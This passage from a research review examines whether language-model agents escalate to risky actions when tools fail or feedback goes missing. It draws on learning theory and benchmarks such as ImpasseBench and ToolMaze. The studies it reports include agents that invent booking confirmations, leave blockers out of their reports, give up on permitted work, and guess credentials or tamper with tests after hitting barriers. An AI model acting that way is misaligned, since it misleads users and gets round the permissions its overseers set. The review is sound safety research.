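The heater's integral grows for as long as the window stays open, but an extinction burst starts soon after the reward stops and fades as unrewarded responses accumulate. If an AI agent showed an extinction burst, it would make many calls in quick succession after the first few failures and then slow down. In a short experiment, researchers could mistake those calls for the beginning of windup.

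People respond in bouts separated by pauses, and *Temporal Dynamics of Extinction-Induced Behavior* attributes the decline in responding during extinction to longer pauses between bouts. Researchers would miss this pattern if they measured only the average response rate. An agent might likewise retry just as quickly within each series of calls but start a new series less often.

None of these animal results is a good test of carry-over, because the experimenters mainly measured behaviour while the reward was absent. They do show another way for old behaviour to return. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) defines *resurgence* as the return of an extinguished response when a newer, alternative response becomes less rewarding. In spontaneous recovery, the response returns after time away from extinction.

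Resurgence can be dangerous in treatment. Therapists may teach a person to ask for something instead of hitting or self-injuring, and then reward the requests less often to make the treatment practical in daily life. *Prevalence of resurgence* found that destructive behaviour returned in 19 of 25 such cases, or 76 per cent. That rate can't be compared directly with the 24 per cent for bursts, because behaviour counts as resurgence if it only exceeds its level in the previous stage of treatment. But the sequence is close to escalation of risk, since a harmful action replaces a safe one that has stopped working. This can happen without any drive that grows with failure.

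### Option exhaustion in a simple learner

Reinforcement learning trains a program with a numerical reward for its actions. Many such programs store an estimate of how much reward each action will bring. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, give the update rule for Q-learning, one of the most common methods. The full rule includes the value of later actions, but if the task ends after one action it reduces to

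new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × reward

The learning rate α determines how far one result moves the estimate of an action's value. Suppose a greedy program, which always takes the action with the higher value, has a safe action valued at 1.0 and a risky one valued at 0.6, with α = 0.1. Then something blocks the safe action, and its reward drops to zero. Each failure multiplies the safe action's value by 0.9, giving 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and, after the fifth failure, 0.59. On the sixth attempt the program takes the risky action.

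After five harmless attempts, the agent takes a dangerous action that was its second-best option at the start. The value of that action has not changed, but the value of the safe action has fallen below it. This is option exhaustion, though to an observer it would look like mounting pressure.

How soon the program switches depends on the learning rate and the value of the risky action. With a learning rate of 0.5, it switches after a single failure. With α back at 0.1 and a risky action worth only 0.2, it tries the safe action 16 times first. If the risky action is instead worth 0.6 and also fails, its value drops to 0.54 and the program returns to the safe action, then alternates between the two as both values decline. This type of learner can therefore mix safe and risky actions with no steady rise in severity.

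Adding safe options separates this explanation from one based on a drive. If the program has three safe actions, each valued at 1.0, and all are blocked, it now needs 15 failures before it tries the risky action, because each safe value must fall below 0.6. If the number of failures alone created the pressure, the extra options should make no difference. A sharper test introduces a new safe action, valued at 0.8, just before the switch to the risky one. The greedy program takes the new action immediately, while an agent with a stored drive toward riskier actions might not.

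The program can also have the option of stopping and asking a person. If that option is worth 0.7, the program stops after four failures, when the value of the safe action has fallen to 0.66, and never tries the risky action. If stopping is worth 0.5, the program tries the risky action first. How an agent ranks its options may therefore matter more than its tolerance for failure.

Carry-over is less decisive here than it was for the heater. Suppose the risky action works and keeps giving a reward of 0.6. The safe action's value stays at 0.59, so the greedy program keeps choosing the risky action even after the block on the safe one lifts. It never tries the safe action again, so that action's value is never updated to reflect that it works.

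Most learners avoid this trap by exploring. If the program picks one of its two actions at random on a tenth of its turns, it tries the safe action about once in 20 turns. Once the block lifts, one success raises the safe action's value from 0.59 to 0.63, and the program returns to that action. But exploratory attempts during a longer block lower the value further. If it has fallen almost to zero, the program needs nine successes to bring it back above 0.6, which takes about 180 turns on average.

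So a value learner can show carry-over that lengthens with the block, which looks very much like windup. But the stored value is a running average of rewards, not a sum of errors. It can't fall below zero in this example, so the delay has a ceiling, whereas an unprotected integral can grow without limit. An experiment that compares only short and medium blocks might miss this difference; it would need very long blocks or the new safe option described above.

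### Zero, unknown or inferred

The example assumes that the program records a reward of zero when it receives none. That assumption is usually correct for a rat, which can see that pressing the lever produced no pellet. Most extinction experiments are therefore closer to a constant failure signal than to missing feedback. A program that stops receiving a reward signal has no way to determine whether its action worked.

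A program can instead skip the update when no reward arrives. The safe action then keeps its value of 1.0 however many rewards are missing, and the program keeps repeating it. This is right if the action is working and only the report is missing. If something has blocked the action, the program repeats it forever without escalating or stopping.

The program can also infer the missing reward by training a second model on the results it has seen and using that model's prediction in the update. The safe value stays at 1.0 if the model predicts a reward of 1, and falls if the model has learned that a certain kind of silence usually means failure. How well this works depends on how accurate the predictions are.

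When only the report is missing, recording zero does more harm in this example than the other two methods. The program counts each missing report as a failure, and after five of them it switches from a safe action that was working to a risky one.

Parisi and colleagues study missing rewards with a Monitored Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a program that observes its situation, acts and receives a reward. The monitored version, which Parisi and others introduced in earlier work, adds a second process, the monitor, that determines whether the program sees the reward. At each step the program sees either the true reward or the symbol ⊥, which means the reward is unobservable. Its goal is still to maximise its total reward, including rewards it never sees. Monitoring can also have a cost, such as a fee for asking a person to check the result.

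The main example is a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The program starts near the left end and can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. Many learning programs explore by optimism, which means giving every untried action a high value until experience lowers it. This works well when rewards are visible, because each lower-than-expected reward leads the program to try something else.

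It fails in the corridor. The program walks to the small coin because it is closer, but observes no reward and so cannot correct its high estimate of the coin's value. Its estimates for the two coins remain equal, so it goes left again. Pressing the button would resolve the uncertainty, but the program rates that as a bad choice because the button carries a known penalty. It repeats the same action indefinitely, with no increase in effort or risk.

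Parisi and colleagues solve the problem by separating exploration from estimated reward. Their program counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. When the least-tried combination has fallen too far behind, the program heads for it, even if this requires pressing the button and taking a penalty. They prove that this method eventually finds the best behaviour, provided the program can reach every situation and every reward is visible under some condition.

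The proof also requires a truthful monitor, which reports either the real reward or nothing. Monitored Markov decision processes with this assumption can model missing feedback but not wrong feedback, such as a stuck sensor's readings or a false success message.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) compared the three treatments in a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot moved around a 10-by-10 grid with eight plants. It earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one or 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At every step it could ask to see its reward, but asking lost it 0.2 points. The best policy was to learn how to water and then stop asking.

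| Treatment of a missing reward | Safe action's value after five missing rewards in the earlier example | What the watering robot learned in Mohammedalamen and Bowling |
|---|---|---|
| Record zero | 0.59 | To ask for its reward all the time |
| Skip the update | 1.0 | To ask only when watering |
| Infer it with a model | 1.0, if the model predicts a reward of 1 | To water well and stop asking |

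The zero rule distorts the robot's choice. Watering a dry plant without asking earns 1 point, but the robot records 0. If it asks, it records 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Asking therefore looks like a gain of 0.8 when it is actually a loss of 0.2, so the robot keeps asking. This is extra effort to restore feedback, and it is harmless here. An AI agent that treats silence as failure might similarly use its calls on status checks, but we can't infer that from a watering robot.

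Inference worked best in this experiment, but the reward model may apply what it learned about familiar plants to a plant whose reward the robot has never seen. The robot may then act on a confident but wrong prediction. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralization. To address it, they train several reward models, sample some of them, and choose actions according to the average of the worst predictions. Suppose eight of ten models predict a reward of 1 for watering an unfamiliar plant, and two predict −1. A robot using the ordinary average, 0.6, would water the plant, but one using the average of the worst two, −1, would leave it alone.

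This method makes the robot more cautious where feedback is missing, which is the opposite of escalation. Designers have to deliberately choose how the robot handles uncertainty to get this caution, because losing feedback doesn't produce it automatically.

Exploration cannot help if the reward is never observable, since any behaviour could then be the best one. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this case "hopeless". For problems in which some rewards may stay hidden forever, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead aims for minimax-optimal behaviour, which does as well as possible under the worst rewards consistent with what the program has observed.

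In these studies, rewards were missing throughout training according to fixed rules. The researchers did not train a program with full feedback, stop the feedback for a while and then restore it. Their results show how different update rules respond to missing rewards, but not how a program behaves after feedback returns.

### Windup in learned controllers

Windup in the literal engineering sense can also occur in reinforcement learning. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) describes it in programs that control a machine with a continuous setting, such as the force of a motor. A neural network produces an average setting, and the program picks a setting at random from around that average. Training then moves the average toward settings that earned a good reward.

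Suppose the motor's limit is 1.0 and full force is usually best. If the program requests 1.2 or 1.5, the motor still delivers 1.0 and the program earns the same good reward, so training can push the average request well past the limit. If requests are sampled with a standard deviation of 0.2, half of them fall below the limit when the average is 1.0, about 2 per cent when it is 1.4, and about one in 700 when it is 1.6. By then nearly every request produces the same action, so the program has practically stopped exploring.

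If conditions later change so that a gentler action would be better, the program will rarely try one and so will be slow to learn it. This delay resembles the heater's slow recovery. The stored quantity here is the network's average, which drifted while the actuator was at its limit. But the drift was caused by good rewards rather than failures, so this form of windup, which depends on saturation, would arise in a program that was doing well.

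The paper suggests back-calculation as a remedy. The program would then need information about what the machine actually did, which the reward alone doesn't provide.

Other researchers combine learning with a conventional controller. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a learning program to tune a controller whose integral stops accumulating when the actuator reaches its limits. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) treats the design of the controller and its back-calculation as a single learning problem. One of the settings determines how quickly the controller recovers from saturation, as the tracking time constant did for the heater.

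A speed controller in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a third design. Like PIDPlus, it gets its integral action from a lagging filter. The filter's input is the limited command, so its stored value can't exceed what the actuator can deliver. Within the limit, the controller is mathematically identical to an ordinary PI controller.

In all three designs, the engineers added the integral themselves, so they knew where to install the protection. A recurrent neural network, which carries a set of internal numbers from one step to the next, could in principle learn to add up errors on its own. That sum would be harder to find because it might be spread over many of those numbers, in which case a designer could not simply cap one of them.

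### From learners to language models

The rats and the Q-learning program update their stored estimates as failures arrive. Most language models don't change during a task, because training has already fixed their weights. A failed tool call adds text to the model's history, but it can't lower a stored value from 1.0 to 0.9 or push an action average past its limit.

The model may still behave as if it kept such estimates. Five error messages in the history could make it less likely to try a sixth time and more likely to try a workaround, and it may have learned in training whether to prefer a workaround to stopping. Extinction experiments and learning programs show that bursts, option exhaustion and windup can all occur in systems that learn, but they can't establish which of these, if any, occur in a language-model agent.

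## What language-model agents do when a tool fails or returns nothing

Fault-injection experiments put a language-model agent in a similar position to a rat whose lever has stopped producing food. Researchers place a layer of software between the agent and its tools. For certain calls, this layer returns an error or a false value instead of the real result, and the researchers record what the agent does next. Some agents try harder, but others overlook the fault, give up, invent the missing result or leave the problem out of their reports.

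### One fault per run

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool use. The tasks involve work such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel, and a typical one contains five user requests. The tools are working programs that keep their own records, so Kraishan could compare the final records from different runs.

The six models came from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each family had one model that reasons at length before acting and one that doesn't. Each model attempted 24 tasks twice under each of five conditions, for 240 runs per model. The two Claude models then repeated all their runs with an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920.

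Kraishan injected no fault in one condition and a single fault per run in the others, usually early in the run. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced error messages. The fourth type of fault let the call succeed but gave the agent a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing. Kraishan excluded runs in which the agent never called the tool that was due to fail, and analysed the other 1,694.

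A separate language model read what each agent wrote after the fault and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human coder on 86 per cent of the 92 runs that both judged.

| Fault | Treated the result as a problem | Called the same tool three or more times in a row | Made three or more identical calls in a row | Final records matched a fault-free run | Extra steps |
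|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | not measured | not measured | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 21.4% | 1.1% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 12.5% | 1.1% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 17.6% | 1.8% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 22.2% | 0.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs, and wrong values in 58.8 per cent. The second figure probably overstates how often they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of the fault-free runs where the call had succeeded. If agents raise false alarms just as often when a value is wrong, they detected only about 44 per cent of the wrong values, calculated as (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8).

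The extra instruction, which told the Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, did not help. They flagged 60.6 per cent of wrong values without it and 59.6 per cent with it.

Most faults had little measurable effect on the outcome. A model's output varies from run to run, so even two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model left matching records only 63.3 per cent of the time. Only a missing tool clearly lowered that rate. However, an agent that reads a wrong price and passes it on to the user can still leave the records correct, so comparing records does not detect this kind of harm.

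Ordinary work, as well as escalating effort, could produce the runs of calls to the same tool. An agent that has to read three files will call the same tool three times, and Kraishan did not count how often such runs occurred without a fault. The highest rate, 22.2 per cent, came with wrong values, which agents often failed to notice. An agent that hasn't noticed a failure has no reason to retry, so at least some of those calls were probably routine.

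Reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their counterparts, yet changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They were no better at recovering. A changed action could be the start of a risky workaround or a sensible correction, and Kraishan didn't record how risky the new actions were.

### Why one fault says little about growth

Suppose two agents each have a 20 per cent chance of trying something reckless after their first failure. One agent's chance stays at 20 per cent after every further failure, while the other's rises by 10 points each time and reaches 70 per cent after the sixth. An experiment with one failure per run would give the same result for both.

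The heater with the open window shows the same problem. If the window is open for only one minute, the integral reaches 1 kilowatt, well within the heater's range, so controllers with and without anti-windup behave identically during and after the fault. They differ only if the window stays open for more than four minutes.

A single fault also leaves most of the agent's safe options untried, so it is a poor test of what agents do when they run out of them. Even if the fault had lasted, Kraishan's limit of 15 tool calls per run would have left room for only about a dozen failures, because the typical fault occurred at the third step.

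### Faults that last

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks. A faulty tool returns either an error message or a wrong value in the right format, such as a negative stock count. The fault affects either the first call only or every call to that tool. In three quarters of the tasks, the agent can reach the goal with other tools. In the rest it has no alternative, so the benchmark scores stopping as a success when the fault affects every call.

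The table gives success rates for two models, with a standard prompt and with a "failure-aware" one.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Error, first call only | Error, lasting | Wrong value, first call only | Wrong value, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.00% | 49.00% | 27.00% | 5.75% | 6.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, failure-aware | 76.25% | 75.50% | 39.50% | 27.75% | 25.25% |
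| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.25% | 59.75% | 30.00% | 6.75% | 9.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, failure-aware | 68.75% | 65.25% | 42.50% | 43.25% | 34.00% |

When an error affects only the first call, the agent just has to call the tool again. Claude's success rate still fell from 77 to 49 per cent with the standard prompt. The failure-aware prompt removed almost all of this loss, so Claude could recover but often didn't by default. Zhu and colleagues also measured recovery cost, which rises with the number of unnecessary calls. For these errors, the failure-aware prompt cut Claude's recovery cost from 49 to 23 per cent.

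That wasted effort is the nearest thing to escalation in these results, but a total can't show whether an agent sped up as its failures mounted. Success rates can't show this either, because an agent facing a lasting error may fail by retrying the broken tool endlessly, giving up, or picking a bad alternative. Zhu and colleagues report that the more complex tasks trapped agents in "futile trial-and-error loops". A researcher with the full records could test for escalation more directly by counting the calls that followed each successive failure.

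Wrong values did far more damage than errors, and with the standard prompt, temporary wrong values did about as much damage as lasting ones. A likely reason is that an agent that accepts a wrong value never calls the tool again, even if a second call would have worked. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) repeated some of the hardest wrong-value tasks with four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models succeeded in 10.9 per cent of runs, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery*, and in 28.1 per cent when a notice attached to the tool's result named the problem and the tools that could help.

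These experiments therefore test only one kind of wrong feedback, false values that resemble normal results, and an agent that accepts one has no failure to respond to. The stuck thermometer, by contrast, always read below target, so the controller kept adding up the error. The equivalent for an agent would be a tool that works but always reports failure, such as a save command that stores the file and then returns an error. An agent using that tool might escalate, and each retry could create another copy of the file.

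### Giving up too soon

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, tested agents on 47 tasks in simulated office, shopping, travel and finance software, with more than 300 tools. Some tool calls failed at random. The models often abandoned a task after a temporary error when they could have tried again. Li and colleagues call this "strategic defeatism" and saw it most in GPT-5, which tended to explain politely why it could not continue.

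| Who did the tasks | Calls per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.9 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.9 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7 | 9% |
| Human volunteers | 10.6 | 94% |

GPT-5.1 made about a quarter as many calls as the human volunteers, and giving up early left its work unfinished. The small Llama model made three times as many calls as the volunteers and completed even fewer tasks than GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate of unintended changes of any model, at 1.4 per cent of the changes its tasks required.

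Giving up after errors can't explain all of GPT-5.1's failures, though. The model failed 81 per cent of its runs, but it averaged 0.33 failed calls per task, so at most a third of its runs can have contained a failed call. (This assumes that Li and colleagues counted temporary errors as failed calls, as their definitions imply.) Even if it had given up after every error, that would account for only about two fifths of its failed runs.

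*Same Error, Different Recovery* directly measured what models did next after an error. When the error was temporary and the correct response was to repeat the call, five of six open models repeated it in at most 37 per cent of cases, and one of those five never did. The models' choices also depended on how the error was worded and where it appeared in the conversation.

When some agents give up early, average effort can rise even if no agent escalates. Suppose half of an experiment's runs make one more call after the first failure and then stop, while the other half make three calls after every failure. The average rises from two calls after the first failure to three after the second, because only the persistent runs are left. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each run with its own earlier steps.

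### Inventing the missing result

An agent can also act as if the tool had worked. *When the Database Fails* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan, 2026) tested six small open models in the role of a booking assistant. Each model received a customer's opening message and a simulated database response. The response was a valid result, a report of no matches, a result of the wrong type (such as trains when the customer asked for a hotel), or an error such as a timeout. The dialogues came from two collections, MultiWOZ and SGD, with 100 from each collection for each type of response.

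| Database response | Invented details, MultiWOZ | Invented details, SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Valid result | 0% | 0% |
| No matches | 34.3% | 23.0% |
| Error | 39.7% | 29.0% |
| Wrong type of result | 47.8% | 31.0% |

These rates are for models without special instructions, which invented details such as venues and booking confirmations. For MultiWOZ, the paper gives an overall rate of invention of 30.5 per cent of failed requests, but the three kinds of failure in the table average 40.6 per cent. The lower figure matches an average that includes the valid results, so it seems to understate how often models invent details after a failure.

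The figures for "no matches" are less certain than the table suggests. The researchers detected inventions by searching the replies for certain word patterns. They also asked nine people to check 60 replies for false claims about bookings or database results, and the majority found none in the 20 or so replies that followed an empty result. That sample mixed replies from all three of the study's prompts, including two designed to prevent inventions. The more detailed of those two gave separate instructions for each kind of failure and halved the overall rate on MultiWOZ.

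When an agent invents a confirmation, the feedback loop registers no error, so the agent has no reason to retry and the customer may arrive at the hotel with no booking. Measuring escalation only by counting retries would miss this failure. Newer and larger models may invent confirmations less often. The experiment ended after one reply, so it can't show whether repeated failures make invention more likely.

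### Leaving the obstacle out of the report

Some agents notice a problem and don't mention it. In two of the tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra not to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. On most other alignment tests, the new models performed much as GPT-6 Astra had, according to the system card's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

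OpenAI treats the behaviour as a form of deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool under "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users".

These omissions make Kraishan's detection rates harder to interpret, because the rates depend on what the agents wrote. An agent that detected a wrong value but didn't mention it would count as having missed it. Its actions might still show that it had detected the error, for instance if it looked up the same value with a different tool.

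When an agent leaves a failure out of its report, it also loses the user's feedback. A user who reads that the work is finished has no reason to restore the missing file or grant the missing permission, so the agent may run into the same obstacle in its next task.

### The case of no response at all

The agents in these experiments always received some response, so none of the experiments tested complete silence. The timeouts in the database study, like Kraishan's, arrived as error messages. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), another test of tool-using agents, a timeout means the first call returns the text "Tool execution timed out". Even the empty database result showed the model that there were no matches.

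A language model runs only when the scaffold calls it, so if the scaffold waits forever for a tool to return, the agent does nothing. The agent can escalate during the wait only if the scaffold calls the model anyway, for example when a timer expires, and gives it some text. That text could be "the call failed" or "no result after ten minutes". The first reports a failure when the outcome is unknown, much like the learning program that recorded a missing reward as zero.

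Many command-line programs print nothing when they succeed, so an agent may reasonably take an empty result as a sign of success. To study how agents respond when missing output signals a fault, researchers would have to use tools that normally confirm success.

A better test would use a person who never replies. Suppose an agent needs a colleague's approval before it deletes old records. The messaging tool confirms that each message was delivered, but the colleague never answers, and the scaffold wakes the agent once every simulated hour. The researchers count the agent's messages per hour and note whether it contacts other people or deletes the records without approval. In a second group of runs, the colleague refuses every hour. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of silence from the effect of a constant failure signal.

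The colleague starts answering promptly after 3 hours in some runs and 12 in others, and gives the agent a new task that also needs approval. If the agent still sends repeated reminders, or no longer waits for permission, it shows carry-over. If windup is the cause, there should be more carry-over after 12 hours than after 3.

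## Experiments that block the task and watch for riskier actions

Several research teams have built experiments in which no legitimate action can finish the task, for example because a colleague refuses every request. The agent still gets feedback that it is failing, so these experiments can't show how agents act when feedback stops. But some of them let failures accumulate for dozens of steps, which the single-fault experiments did not.

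### Twelve ways to block a repair

Chen and colleagues, whose sqlparse agent guessed credentials, built the ImpasseBench benchmark from 102 bug repairs in ten Python projects. An agent can complete each repair when the environment works. The researchers then added one of twelve faults, which call for different responses.

| Kind of fault | Examples | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier (six faults) | Write-protected source code, a full disk, a missing software package | Stop and ask for outside help |
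| Limit on testing (three faults) | Unreadable test files | Save the repair and report it as untested |
| Temporary fault (two faults) | A call that fails once or twice and then works | Try again |
| Missing bug (one fault) | Code that already works as the user wants | Report that there is nothing to repair |

An agent that gives up at the first error therefore fails the temporary faults, and one that never gives up fails the lasting barriers.

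The agents ran on eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, and two sizes of Qwen3-Coder. Each combination of model, repair and fault had one run with basic tools and one with an extra tool for handing over. The 19,371 runs could each last up to 80 steps. This limit was generous, since 98.5 per cent of runs with a temporary fault or none finished within it. Even with the basic tools, an agent could end a run honestly by submitting its work and marking it as unverified.

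### When an agent has seen enough

To judge whether an agent stopped in time, Chen and colleagues mark the step at which its own tool results contain enough evidence of the barrier. They call this step t*. It is the first step by which

- the agent has received the expected error k times in a row,
- some result has revealed the cause, and
- if the problem is a missing package, an attempt to install it has failed.

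Fixed rules, rather than a language model, search the record for these signs. For a read-only disk, k is 1 because a single error message reports the failed write and names the cause. For a sandbox (the isolated computer the agent works on) that stops responding, k is 3 because the temporary version of the same fault clears after two errors. For write-protected source code, the agent must also have either seen who owns the files or tried and failed to change their permissions. Reaching t* means that the agent has good reason to stop, though repair may still be possible.

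Under the lasting barriers, agents with the basic tools reached t* in 98.6 per cent of runs, at step 7.5 on average. They then made another 38.9 calls on average, and 34.0 per cent of runs continued to the step limit. In 3.89 per cent of runs, the agent made an unsafe request after t*. Chen and colleagues count five kinds of unsafe request: guessing credentials, reading protected credentials, and three ways of tampering with existing tests. A request counts even if the system refuses it.

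These averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Repairs completed with no fault | Calls after t* | Runs that reached the limit | Runs with an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0% | 4.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0% | 0.37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% | 4.24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% | 18.05% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% | 0.55% |
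| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% | 3.31% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0% |

Four of the eight models almost always stopped unaided. They include the two best at repairing code and the two worst, so skill at the task doesn't explain which models stop. Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards finished tasks, but did not test this by comparing models trained differently.

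Persistence and risk also seem not to come from a single drive, because the most persistent models were not the riskiest. Haiku used up its steps in nine runs out of ten and almost never made an unsafe request. Sol always stopped by itself, after about 11 further calls, yet it made unsafe requests in 4 per cent of runs. Sol and Flash were about equally risky per call, with between three and four runs turning unsafe for every 1,000 calls after t*, compared with fewer than 0.1 for Haiku.

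The long runs do not show that effort accelerated, either, because an agent in this benchmark can make at most one call per step. Persistence also took different forms in different models. When the sandbox stopped responding for good, Kimi and Haiku each made more than 70 further calls on average. Exact repeats made up 79 per cent of Kimi's calls but only 6 per cent of Haiku's, so checking for identical calls would detect Kimi's persistence but not Haiku's.

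### Whether risk grows after the evidence

Chen and colleagues found that every unsafe request under the lasting barriers came after t*, and they conclude that over-persistence drives unsafe workarounds. This result partly reflects how early t* comes. It falls at step 7.5 and 38.9 calls follow, so about 84 per cent of a typical run lies after it.

Early timing can't be the whole explanation, because if unsafe requests were equally likely at every step, about 27 of the 166 runs that contained one should have had their first before t*, and none did. But agents usually spend their first steps reading the code, and they have no reason to guess a password until something denies them access. The sqlparse agent met the barrier at step 12 and reached t* at step 13, so it had almost no time between the two to make an unsafe request. With a read-only disk there is no time between them, because the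 agent first meets the barrier and gets sufficient evidence of it from the same error message. Finding that unsafe requests came after the evidence therefore shows little more than that they came after the agent ran into the barrier.

A test for windup has to show whether the risk rises between t* and the end of the run. Flash's 18 per cent over 59.5 calls could come from a constant chance of about 0.33 per cent per call, or from a chance that starts near zero and climbs. To tell these apart, a researcher could divide the steps after t* into blocks of ten and count, for each block, how many of the runs still going without an unsafe request make their first one there. Chen and colleagues don't report this calculation, but they plan to release all the runs, so others could do it.

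With the basic tools, agents made unsafe requests in 166 of 4,344 runs with a lasting barrier, but in only 1 of 4,524 runs with any other fault and in none of the 816 runs without a fault. Some of the other faults also involved denied permissions. For example, agents that could not read the tests could still repair the code, and they rarely tried to bypass the restriction. Risky requests were thus concentrated in runs where no useful work remained. Option exhaustion predicts this pattern, but a drive that grows with failure would predict it too.

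### A tool for handing over

In the other half of the runs, Chen and colleagues gave the agent a tool that ends the run and files a request for human help. In the request, the agent states what blocked it, what it tried, what help it needs and when work can resume. The instructions told agents to use the tool for lasting problems they could not solve themselves, so the results show the combined effect of the tool and the instruction.

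| Outcome under lasting barriers | Basic tools | With the handover tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which the evidence sufficed | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Average calls after that step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs the agent ended within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after it | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents didn't find the evidence any sooner, but they acted on it more often. The rate of reaching the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi and 65 for Haiku. The number of runs with unsafe requests fell from 166 to 29, of which 24 were Flash's, but Haiku's count rose slightly, from three to five.

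Shorter runs account for some of the fall, but perhaps not all of it. The number of unsafe runs per 1,000 calls after t* also fell, from about 1.0 to 0.4 across all models and from about 3.0 to 1.5 for Flash alone. So agents may have chosen differently at each step as well as stopping sooner. Or risk may be concentrated late in a run, so that cutting off the last steps would lower this rate even if the agent's choices at each step stayed the same. The step-by-step calculation would settle this as well.

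The tool fits the Q-learning example, in which the program never took the risky action once it could ask a person and valued that option highly enough. This match does not rule out windup, because an agent that hands the task over early also experiences fewer failures.

Some agents handed over too soon. When the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, 10 of 816 runs with the tool ended in a handover with the code unchanged, nine of them by Terra. Terra's success rate on the two temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 per cent. Whether Terra handed over seems to have depended on which tool failed first. It did so in 9 of the 15 runs where the file editor gave the first error and in none of the 87 where the command line did, though the fault was the same. The first tool to fail depended on the agent's earlier actions, so this doesn't prove that the editor's error caused the handovers.

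A handover also has to be useful to whoever receives it. Chen and colleagues used Terra to grade 3,149 of the requests, hiding which model had written each one. It rated 74.1 per cent as containing enough information to act on. Nearly all explained the barrier and the help needed, but 35.7 per cent gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done and checked. Terra graded its own requests higher than any other model's, and Chen and colleagues did not compare its grades with human ones.

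### A reminder, and a barrier that lifts

Qwen3-Coder 30B used the handover tool in only 19.7 per cent of its blocked runs and usually submitted its work as unverified instead. For this model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the scaffold that checks tool results for patterns of evidence. One pattern consists of a denied edit, a sign that the administrator owns the file, and a refused attempt to change its permissions. When a pattern is complete, the monitor adds one message that lists these observations with their step numbers and prompts the agent to consider what work is still possible. It also offers a partly completed handover request, but the agent remains free to continue.

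The monitor was tested on 102 new repairs, each under five of the lasting barriers, which gave 510 runs with the monitor and 510 without. The handover tool was available in all of them. The monitor raised the share of runs with a handover from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent. The effect was largest for write-protected source code, where handovers rose from 4 of 102 runs to 79. Handovers did not rise when the sandbox stopped responding (62 runs without the monitor and 59 with it), because the monitor sends no reminder for connection errors, which might be temporary.

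The monitor's effect on safety is unknown, because this model made no unsafe requests in either group. Its effect on ordinary work is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues had required in advance that success on 149 unblocked repairs not fall, and that the margin of error exclude a fall of more than 3 points. Success fell from 50.3 to 49.0 per cent, and the margin of error allowed for a fall of up to 10.7 points, so the result met neither requirement. The difference is probably due to chance, because the monitor never sent a reminder in those runs.

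This follow-up also bears directly on windup, because when an agent handed over, a script removed the barrier and the agent resumed work with its history intact and its remaining steps. Final repairs rose from 7.6 per cent without the monitor to 21.8 per cent with it, mainly because more agents asked for help and got it.

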